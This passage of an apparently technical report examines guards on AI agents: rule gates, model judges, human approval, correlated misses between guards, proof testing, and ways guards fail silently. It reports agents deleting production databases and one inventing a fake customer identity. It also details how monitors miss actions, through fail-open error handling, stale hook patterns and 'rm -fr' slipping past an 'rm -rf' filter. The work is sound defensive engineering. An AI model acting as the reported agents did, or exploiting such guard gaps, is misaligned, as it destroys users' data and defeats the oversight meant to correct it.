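Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt preserved far more of the useful work, but a warning isn't fully a guard because the agent can ignore it.

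In driving simulations, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3 and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning, depending on the scenario. The shortest warning is too short to be useful. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

The method suits dangers that build up gradually in familiar states, but it handles rare dangers poorly because it learned each chain from only 30 runs. A state that occurs in 1 task in 10,000 has a 99.7 percent chance of being absent from all 30, and then it is absent from the chain too. For states with very few observations, the household version relies heavily on a default that adds one to the count of every permitted next step. The monitor also can't react to a fact that its designer left out. In the cloud example, it would need "the protected list is present"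 among its yes-or-no facts, and a designer who thought to include that fact could write a gate for it.

### Judges and people

A judge can apply a policy that nobody has turned into rules. It can assess whether the insurance covers a customer's reason for cancelling, or detect that an agent asked to remove duplicates is about to remove everything. It may recognize a state that no designer foresaw if the text it reads contains some sign of it. If the list of protected resources comes back empty, a judge might flag it, but it has no record to check the list against unless the harness supplies one.

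Yu and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge with a rule-based checker on a sample of calls from their customer-service runs. When both applied the same policy clauses, they disagreed on 77 calls. The judge got plain facts wrong in 30 of these, including four where it said that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The checker missed a violation in three, and most of the rest depended on how to interpret the policy. But when the judge read the whole policy, it flagged 14 calls under clauses that the checker's rules didn't cover. Rules are therefore the better choice for checking dates and fares, and a judge may be useful for the parts of the policy that rules don't cover. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) also gives some statistical support for using both. It reports that two judges tend to miss the same actions, while the misses of a rule layer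 and a judge overlap much less.

People can know things that aren't in any database or conversation. An engineer might remember that the database labeled "temporary" went into production last year. For that to help, the approval request has to show which database the agent wants to delete. Adam and colleagues point out that permission prompts rely on the user to work out the effect of something like a shell command, and that frequent prompts tire people. Alexey Grigorev approved "terraform destroy" at DataTalks.Club without realizing that it now applied to production.

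A gate can at least check that the agent has asked the customer to confirm a change. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, missing customer confirmation accounted for 61 percent of the airline gate's rejections and 84 percent of the retail gate's. Each confirmation covers only one attempt that the gate allows, so retrying after a failure requires a new one. This matters after a timeout, when the first attempt may have worked.

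### Does blocking help or hurt the agent?

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got a much less favorable result than Reddy and colleagues on an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded versions, the same model planned each step, proposed the action and then judged it under different instructions. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in a row the software accepted the last proposal.

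The researchers report that the judge intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden proposals. But agents recovered from at most about 21 percent of blocked actions in the main comparison, and almost never in some retail settings. No setup completed more than 5.3 percent of tasks without a violation. Guarded agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as unguarded ones.

The low recovery rate makes rejections look more harmful than they were. Even in guarded runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error, agents completed only 21.3 percent of tasks, compared with 18.7 percent in runs with rejections but no tool errors. In runs with both, they completed 7.7 percent. That is worrying for rare states, which often cause tool errors and risky proposals together.

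The 94 percent figure also can't cover every violation. In retail, the final audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs. One agent, whose customer was reluctant to give personal details, logged in as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. But the judge with the written safety rules intervened in at most 157 of 345 retail runs, so it must have missed many of these identifiers. The rule about accepting the last proposal after three rejections explains few of the misses, because only 28 runs in the whole study reached that point.

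The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that an agent may not recover after a rejection. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times. The differences come mostly from the guard and the scoring. Reddy and colleagues' gates looked up facts in the database with almost no overhead, whereas Sah and colleagues had a small model check its own work, which required extra model calls. In the airline tasks, the forbidden changes also made the final database wrong, so blocking them could raise the score. But the final database can still be correct when an agent invents an identity, so blocking that action makes the run safer but can only lower the ordinary success rate.

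Yu and colleagues tested a gate and a judge in the same harness, which allows a more direct comparison. With their gate, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in the retail tasks. Ordinary success rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent in airline and fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent in retail, though neither change is statistically clear for a single run. Safe success rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent in airline and from 41.0 to 47.8 percent in retail. The retail gain almost disappears if one "yes" may cover several announced changes, rather than each change requiring a separate confirmation.

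Replacing the gate with a judge left the success rate about the same but made runs 74 percent longer. With a locally run model as the judge, the share of airline tasks solved in all five runs was 16 percent, compared with 32 percent for the gate. This supports the view that much of the performance loss Sah and colleagues measured came from using a weak judge rather than from blocking itself.

### Handing control to something simpler

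When a guard rejects an action, the agent still chooses what to do next. Engineers of aircraft and vehicles often use the Simplex architecture, which takes control away instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe within defined limits, and a monitor that switches control between them. The simple controller may only be able to brake or hover, since it doesn't have to finish the journey.

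The monitor must switch to the simple controller early enough for it to prevent the accident. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 meters, to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the car covers another 10 meters between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over control when an obstacle is still 50 meters away, regardless of the complex controller's next command. *ADMITBench* (2026) notes that a variant called Black-Box Simplex works even when the complex controller's internals are unavailable, as they usually are with a language model.

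The other two parts are hard to define for an office or coding agent. A car's distance to an obstacle can be measured as it shrinks, but the agent at PocketOS went from a credential mismatch to a deleted database with a single request, so there was no such distance to measure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly contrasts shields for continuously operating controllers with the separate changes that an agent proposes to a cloud system, where the danger comes from what a change means.

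It is also unclear what the simple controller should do. Stopping is often safe, for example when the agent has only read files. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. If it has switched off a service for maintenance, stopping leaves the service off. Undoing the work can also be dangerous if other people have since used the new records. The safe response depends on the task and on how far the agent has got, so there is no single equivalent of braking. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether such methods transfer to language-model agents.

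Designers can still prepare a modest fallback. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose checking whether engineers have approved the system for the current state and, if not, restricting the plan or handing over to a person. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an industrial agent limited to pre-approved actions, with a simulation before each real one and rules for halting safely. The cloud agent's fallback could be to keep read access, lose the ability to delete, and report which resources it has already removed. That works because a cleanup can wait, but an agent repairing a failed payment system would need a different fallback.

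### Unforeseen causes and foreseeable effects

The main objection to fixed rules is that people write them for cases they have imagined, but latent defects cause trouble in ones nobody imagined. The evidence partly supports this. Of the 40 violations that got past Yu and colleagues' retail gate, 21 broke two clauses for which their software had never produced a rule. Zheng and colleagues add that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant part of its state.

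The objection is much stronger against rules about causes than against rules about effects. Someone listing the ways an agent might come to delete production data would probably not have thought of an archive that replaces a state file in the middle of a cleanup. But the rule "never delete production data" applies whatever the cause, and a guard that enforced it at the point of deletion would have stopped the losses at both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) builds a guard on this principle. The guard's requirements apply to what an action does, and they still apply when a tool fails and the agent tries another route, which is how both deletions came about.

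There are also fewer harmful effects to check for than causes that could produce them. Yu and colleagues tested their gate against nine kinds of deliberate attack on a simulated bank account and found that seven depended on who would receive the money. The same reasoning applies to accidents, since many different mistakes could send a payment to the wrong person.

A guard that enforces a rule about effects still has to determine what the effect will be. The words "terraform destroy" don't show what the command will delete, so the guard would have to obtain the list of affected resources first, or the cloud provider would have to enforce the rule on each deletion. Enforcing the rule also requires a reliable way to identify production data. In the cloud example, the production database is labeled "temporary", and a guard that relies on the label will allow the deletion. The guard will also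 miss kinds of harm that nobody listed, such as overwriting every price with zero.

The wording of a rule can determine whether an action runs when information is missing. If the relevant list is empty, "Reject the deletion if the resource is on the protected list" allows every deletion, while "Allow the deletion only if the resource is on the disposable list" blocks every deletion. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for confirmations and authorizations in their software, because a missing fact then stops the action. With that form, the moved file in the cloud example would have caused a morning's delay instead of the loss of a database.

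Strict rules can also stop much legitimate work. In simulated tasks on the messaging service Slack, Yu and colleagues replaced a rule that never fired with a broader one that checked every recipient or other target the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 trials to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. Many of the ordinary tasks required the agent to find the right target by reading, and the rule could not distinguish a target found that way from a mistaken one.

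## Do several guards fail independently of one another?

The usual argument for having several guards is that their miss rates multiply, so two guards that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions should together miss 1 percent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the argument to ten protections that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if they fail independently, but a tenth of the time if they always fail in the same cases, which is no better than having one protection.

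Two guards are independent if knowing that one missed a harmful action doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. Their separate miss rates don't show whether they are independent, because two guards that each miss 10 of 100 harmful actions may miss the same 10 or have no misses in common.

### Why guards miss the same actions

Guards can share an input, such as the protected list in the cloud example. They can share training, so two judges learn to treat similar commands as normal. They can also share infrastructure, such as a server that runs both. Engineers can remove many of these links, but guards with nothing in common may still miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any guard to recognize.

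Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula based on work by the researchers Eckhardt and Lee. It describes a model that writes code and another that checks it, but it works equally well for two guards. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that the first and second guards miss action x. Then:

P(both miss) = average of a(x) × average of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

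The covariance is positive if the actions that are hard for one guard tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 90 percent of harmful actions are easy, and each guard misses 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, and each guard misses 82 percent of those. Each guard then misses 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 6.8 percent of all harmful actions get past both guards, compared with the 1 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. A third guard of the same kind reduces this only to 5.5 percent, whereas multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1 percent.

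### The beta factor

When several protections fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The usual measure is the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. For two guards that each miss a share p of harmful actions, a simple version is:

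P(both miss) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers misses that coincide by chance, and the second covers misses with a shared cause. If p is 0.1 and β is 0.1, the terms are 0.0081 and 0.01. The guards together miss 1.8 percent, nearly twice the 1 percent we would get by multiplying their miss rates.

Shared causes matter more when the guards are better. If each of two guards misses 1 action in 1,000, and 5% of those misses have a shared cause (β = 0.05), both guards will miss about 1 action in a million by chance and 50 in a million through shared causes. Adding a third guard would not reduce the 50, under the model's assumption that a shared cause defeats every guard at once.

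Engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for a safety system's logic unit, and between 1 and 10 percent for its sensors and the devices that carry out its commands. Rausand and Lundteigen consider the scores somewhat arbitrary, and they were not designed for language models.

Their distinction between a root cause and a coupling factor is easier to apply to agents. In the cloud example, the root cause is that a colleague moved the file, and the coupling factor is that both the gate and the agent's tool depend on it. Forbidding people to move the file would prevent one kind of accident, but having the gate read a different record would also protect the gate if someone emptied the file or the disk failed.

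### Separate programs with the same mistakes

The best-known test of independence involved ordinary programs. It tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

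Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

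About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one point can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

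Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others. Or compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily, so that a larger share of the mistakes that remain are common ones. If so, testing each guard separately could leave behind the defects that several guards share.

The experiment used one small program, and the researchers did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of describing it inaccurately.

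Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They had 23 models each attempt the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

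The most common mistake appeared in code from different vendors' models and in all three languages. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. This pattern would be expected if about 18 of the 48 programs shared one mistake, because any two of them in a group would outvote the third program on the same few hundred inputs. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one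 program made, including nearly all the 10,469 failures of the worst program, but did little about the shared one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found a similar effect. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

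They also report that failures coincide more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, which would matter for rare states, but the evidence is weak. Their score for coincident failures was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on unusual ones. However, the score also rises with the number of tests, and each problem had about 21 unusual tests and only 10 ordinary ones. The extra tests alone would raise the score to about 3.0.

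### A rule layer and four judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* measured the overlap between guards directly. It used 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 were harmful enough that a guard should block them. One guard was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were models acting as judges, namely GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

| Pair | Missed by each | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
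|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The number of actions that the rules and the judge together missed was very close to the prediction. The two judges together missed almost five times as many as predicted, but only half as many as either missed alone. This corresponds to a β of about 46 percent in the beta-factor formula, far above the 1 to 10 percent in the checklist for sensors.

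The study also converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent guards that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the geometric mean of the real guards' miss rates:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For two guards, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. For the rules and Opus, it is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125. Dividing the logarithm of the joint rate by that of the mean gives n = −4.38/−2.13, or about 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, n = −2.96/−2.25, or about 1.32. The rules and Opus therefore work like two independent guards, while Haiku and Opus work like about one and a third.

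The same pattern held for the other pairs. Two judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules plus one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies helped little. GPT-5.5 and a judge from DeepSeek were worth only 1.26 layers on the actions both read, when requests for human review counted as misses.

A guard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other guards. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, again counting requests for review as misses. But the extra rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. The original rules caught 17 to 28 of the actions each group had missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

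Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion by argument. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. They recommend that researchers often favor a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. Their analysis is mostly about how developers train and design models, not about particular guards, but the same arithmetic applies to guards. Adding a second guard that independently missed 40 percent of harmful actions to Opus would give a joint miss rate of 4.2 percent. Haiku misses only 10.5 percent on its own, but adding it to Opus gives a joint miss rate of 5.2 percent.

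### How far the measurement applies

People or language models wrote the actions for the tests, so the mix may differ from what agents do by accident. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the guards, but that limitation matters less for accidents than for attacks.

The low joint miss rate also depends on rules that suit the task. The standard rules missed 52.9 percent of the harmful actions in one collection, which covered cloud accounts, databases and software release systems, areas the rules were not designed for. Even if such a rule layer fails fully independently of the judge, it lets through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

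The close match between 1.3 and 1.4 percent is partly luck. With only seven joint misses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rules and Opus runs from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. The study failed to show that the rules and judges were independent within limits set beforehand. It also pooled three collections of actions. Within the collections, the odds that a judge missed an action were roughly two to four times as high if the rules had missed it too. None of these differences was statistically clear, but pooling can hide a real overlap if the rules do worst on actions that the judges usually catch.

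Some results depend on what happens after a guard refers an action for human review. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if a person stops all 47, and 9.8 percent if nobody responds and the actions run. Switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company that automatically approves unanswered referrals should count them as misses.

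### When guards rely on the same record

Every guard in these tests read only a description of the proposed action, so the results cannot show what happens when two guards look up the same record and it is wrong.

In the cloud example, suppose a gate and a judge both rely on the protected list. When the list is correct, each independently misses 10 percent of harmful deletions, so an engineer who tests them with the correct list will find that 1 percent get past both. When the list is empty, both miss every harmful deletion.

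But an agent with the correct list seldom tries to delete a protected database. Suppose 90 of every 100 attempts occur because the list is empty, and the other 10 have unrelated causes. The empty list also disables both guards, so they miss all 90 attempts in the first group. They miss an average of 0.1 in the second, which makes their joint miss rate in real use about 90 percent.

A different gate could ignore the list and query the cloud provider to find out whether anyone has used the database in the past day. Some important databases are seldom used, so suppose this gate misses 20 percent of harmful deletions, whether or not the list is correct. In an ordinary test, it misses twice as many as the old gate. But it lets through only 18 of the 90 deletions caused by the empty list, so the joint miss rate in real use falls from about 90 to 18 percent.

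A second copy of the list won't help much if it updates automatically, because it will soon be empty too. A judge that reads the agent's conversation has a similar problem. In the earlier hotel example, the booking tool reported a change that never took effect. A judge would read the same false "success" as the agent and have no reason to flag moving the airport pickup.

Human approval can also depend on the agent's information. If the request shows only the agent's statement that a database is unused, the person has nothing to check it against. Ghanem adds that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. An approval screen could first show facts from the provider, such as the database's size and when someone last used it, and show the judge's verdict only after the person has answered.

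### How to test for independence

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, the model they descend from, the vendor and its training methods, the surrounding software and context, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying a judge from another vendor changes only some of these. Both vendors may have trained on much of the same public text, and the company may give both models the same instructions and records.

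For guards around an agent, engineers can test four kinds of separation:

| What should differ | Test | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Remove, empty or backdate one record at a time, then propose an action that both guards should block. | Both guards allow it. |
| Method | Give both guards the same harmful actions. Compare the share that both miss with the product of their miss rates. | The share is much larger than the product. |
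| Credentials | List everything that the agent's credential can change. | It can edit a guard's rules or delete a backup. |
| Storage and machines | In a copy of the system, switch off one disk or server at a time. | Two protections disappear together. |

Checking credentials and storage requires no statistics. At PocketOS, for example, it could have shown that one token could delete both the production volume and the backups stored with it.

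Testing whether two guards fail independently requires a fairly large set of harmful actions. Out of 300, two independent guards that each miss 10.5 percent should both miss about 3 of the same actions, while a pair like Haiku and Opus should both miss about 16. Engineers should count the results separately for each system state, because an average over mostly ordinary states would hide a rare state in which both guards always fail.

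Some of the harmful actions should come from the agent itself. A judge built on the same model may find the agent's mistakes reasonable, even if it recognizes mistakes that people wrote for a test. Ghanem proposes a ratio that detects this:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own harmful actions / miss rate on harmful actions from an independent source

If a judge misses 30 percent of the agent's own mistakes and 10 percent of those in the comparison set, ρ is 3. Independence would give a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1 is better than independence, because it means the judge is especially good at catching this agent's mistakes. The comparison is fair only if both sets contain similar kinds of action, since the agent's own mistakes may otherwise be harder to recognize. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that build, defend and test software fail together across all three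 roles.

Testing can't show that very good guards fail independently. If two guards each miss 1 harmful action in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same action 1 time in a million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take three million harmful test actions without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software needs, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it for granted. A shared dependence on one record is much easier to find, because a few trials with the record removed can show that both guards need it.

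## How do guards themselves fail without anyone noticing?

A guard that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to block, so a broken guard is also a latent defect, triggered when the agent makes the mistake the guard should stop. For example, if a company's agent tries to delete a protected database about once a year, the guard can break in January and nobody will know until an attempt succeeds in November.

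### Proof tests

Emergency valves in chemical plants can also fail unnoticed, because they may stay open for years before they have to close at once. Engineers deal with this by proof testing, which means triggering the valve at regular intervals and repairing it if it doesn't close.

Suppose a guard breaks silently at a rate of λ per month, and engineers test it every T months and repair any fault immediately. The probability that it is broken t months after a test is about λt, as long as that number is small. This rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so on average:

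probability that the guard is broken ≈ λT/2

If a guard has a 1 percent chance of failing unnoticed each month, it will be broken on average about 6 percent of the time with yearly tests (0.01 × 12/2) and 0.5 percent of the time with monthly tests. A guard that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful actions when it works would therefore miss about 6 in 100 on average if engineers tested it once a year. Better rules would barely change that figure, but monthly tests would cut it to about 0.6 in 100.

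*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the formula on the condition that real emergencies are much rarer than tests. Otherwise, an accident will probably reveal the broken guard before a test does.

An HSE example also shows how much an incomplete test can miss. A valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant can test it fully only every four years, so it is out of action 3.2 percent of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects faults that account for 0.009 of that rate, reduces this to 1.5 percent. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4 percent, because the remaining faults are detected only by the full test.

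For the cloud agent, a proof test could work like this:

1. An engineer creates an empty database and adds it to the protected list.
2. Every hour, a small program sends a delete call for that database through the agent's harness, using the agent's tool and credential.
3. The program checks that the gate rejected the call for the right reason and that the database still exists.
4. It sends a second delete call for a disposable resource that the gate should allow, because a gate that rejects everything would pass the first check.
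5. If either result is wrong or missing, the program alerts an engineer through a channel that doesn't depend on the harness.

The test program should send the calls itself. If it asked the agent to delete the database, the agent's model might refuse, and the gate would go untested.

This test would have caught the moved file in the cloud example within an hour, before the agent ran the next morning, but it would not have revealed a production database that nobody had put on the list. At a failure rate of 1 percent a month, hourly tests bring λT/2 down to about 7 in a million. But if the tests miss a tenth of the faults, and engineers find those only in a yearly review, the guard is still broken about 0.6 percent of the time.

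Unlike valves, which wear out, software usually breaks because someone changed something, so engineers should also run the test after every change to the tools, the credentials or the guard.

### Errors that turn into approvals

When a guard can't return a verdict, perhaps because its server is down, it fails open if the action goes ahead anyway and fails closed if the action is blocked.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional guard in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The guard asks a language model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. It allows the call if the request fails, or if the reply is empty or the guard can't interpret it. Five of the six paths through the guard's code end in approval. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the first guard has already turned the error into an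 ordinary "allow".

Another system, STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a reply of "no" in lower case counts as approval.

Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. They found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of the systems. The code had checks both before and after the call in 82 percent of the places, but only 5.3 percent met every requirement the researchers thought necessary, which is a demanding standard. Most of the gaps had no security consequences, and the missing check would have hindered a workable attack in only one of the 146 fail-open cases. This is less reassuring about accidents, which can happen without an attacker if an outage coincides with a mistake by the agent.

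Some guards fail open by default. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, which are programs that run at set points, such as before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, if a hook relies on a web server and the request fails, the action goes ahead unless the user has chosen "block".

### Rules that no longer match

A guard can also fail because it never runs, even if its code is correct. Claude Code's hooks select tool calls by the tool's name. Suppose a team writes a hook that matches every tool from a database server, then installs the same server as part of a plugin. The plugin's name becomes part of each tool's name, so the old pattern no longer matches. Claude Code skips the hook and applies its normal permissions without showing an error.

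Guards that match patterns in a command's text have a similar weakness. An example hook in the reference blocks commands containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. The hook misses "rm -fr", which does the same thing. Anthropic calls its own command filter for hooks "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for firm limits.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of written rules for coding agents, also found from its ledger and audits that statements not covered by any check kept going out of date as workflows changed. Proof tests can go out of date too. A test that still uses a tool's old name may pass while the agent's real calls bypass the guard, so it should take the name from the harness's current list of tools.

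### Checks that expire before the action

A guard may check the state correctly, but the state can change before the action runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and the stale check in the DynamoDB outage was one. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Yuxiang Peng and Xiaodi Wu, 2026) gives an example. A team has a limit of 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to spend 1 more. The guard checks both requests before either payment goes through, so it allows both, and the team spends 11.

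The risk grows with the delay. If a record changes at random about once an hour, the chance that it changes within 1.7 seconds is about 1 in 2,000. If the action waits an hour for a person's approval, the chance is 63 percent.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office tasks and found that in 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed in between. In a simulated Slack workspace, the gap between two dependent tool calls averaged 1.7 seconds, and combining the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. Their automatic detector, which used only the tools' descriptions, caught at most 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences. With all their defenses in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable gap fell only from 12 to 8 percent.

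Browser agents leave longer gaps between reading a page and acting on it, because they may spend around ten seconds planning each click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while they were planning. All ten agents failed when prices or stock levels changed. In a further test of one agent, a warning about page updates made no measurable difference. Checking for changes immediately before each click prevented the failure in all 14 test cases and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. The researchers timed many of the changes to fall within the gap, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal browsing. The check also interrupts the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement.

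When a person must approve an action, the system can recheck the state afterwards, but it may then have to refuse what the person just allowed. Or it can reserve the money while the person decides, and turn away other requests that need it. Peng and Xiaodi Wu tested both methods in simulated purchasing with deliberately scarce budgets and stock. With an existing policy tool from Microsoft, an average of 12.6 of the 71.6 completed workflows per run relied on an outdated decision. Either method reduced this to zero.

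A second check helps only if it covers what has changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which the software rechecked the user, the file's location, the type of operation and the version of the permissions before carrying out an approved write. It didn't check whether the file itself had changed, so it overwrote a newer version.

### Approval by habit

False alarms can make a human guard less attentive. Operators of the Therac-25 grew used to its error messages. The baggage gate tested by Reddy and colleagues was so imprecise that a person who had to review every alarm would probably soon stop reading them.

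Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are for safe commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness. The August report gives better evidence from a coding study in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the request appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more others. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers do.

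Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a judge that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons about the calls that the first has flagged and releases those it considers safe. Anthropic published these results in March:

| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
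|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but without it the alarms would be nearly useless to a person. If 1 call in 10,000 is harmful, the first stage alone raises about 850 false alarms for each harmful call. Both stages together raise about 40, so roughly 1 alarm in 50 is real. After most blocks, auto mode lets the agent try something safer, and it involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

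With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The judge also doesn't receive the tools' replies, so it couldn't detect that a protected list had come back empty.

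Anthropic has strengthened the judge since March. In the August experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed. If both had reviewed every command, the miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the difference between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

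Frequent approval requests also lead people to remove the guard. Anthropic reports that almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A developer may write such a rule for one afternoon's work, but it remains in force afterward. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

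### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of failures that got past automated checks. Wu built and runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through messaging apps. It has 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which verify that the system follows its own rules. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was wrong but no automated indicator showed a problem. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

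| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
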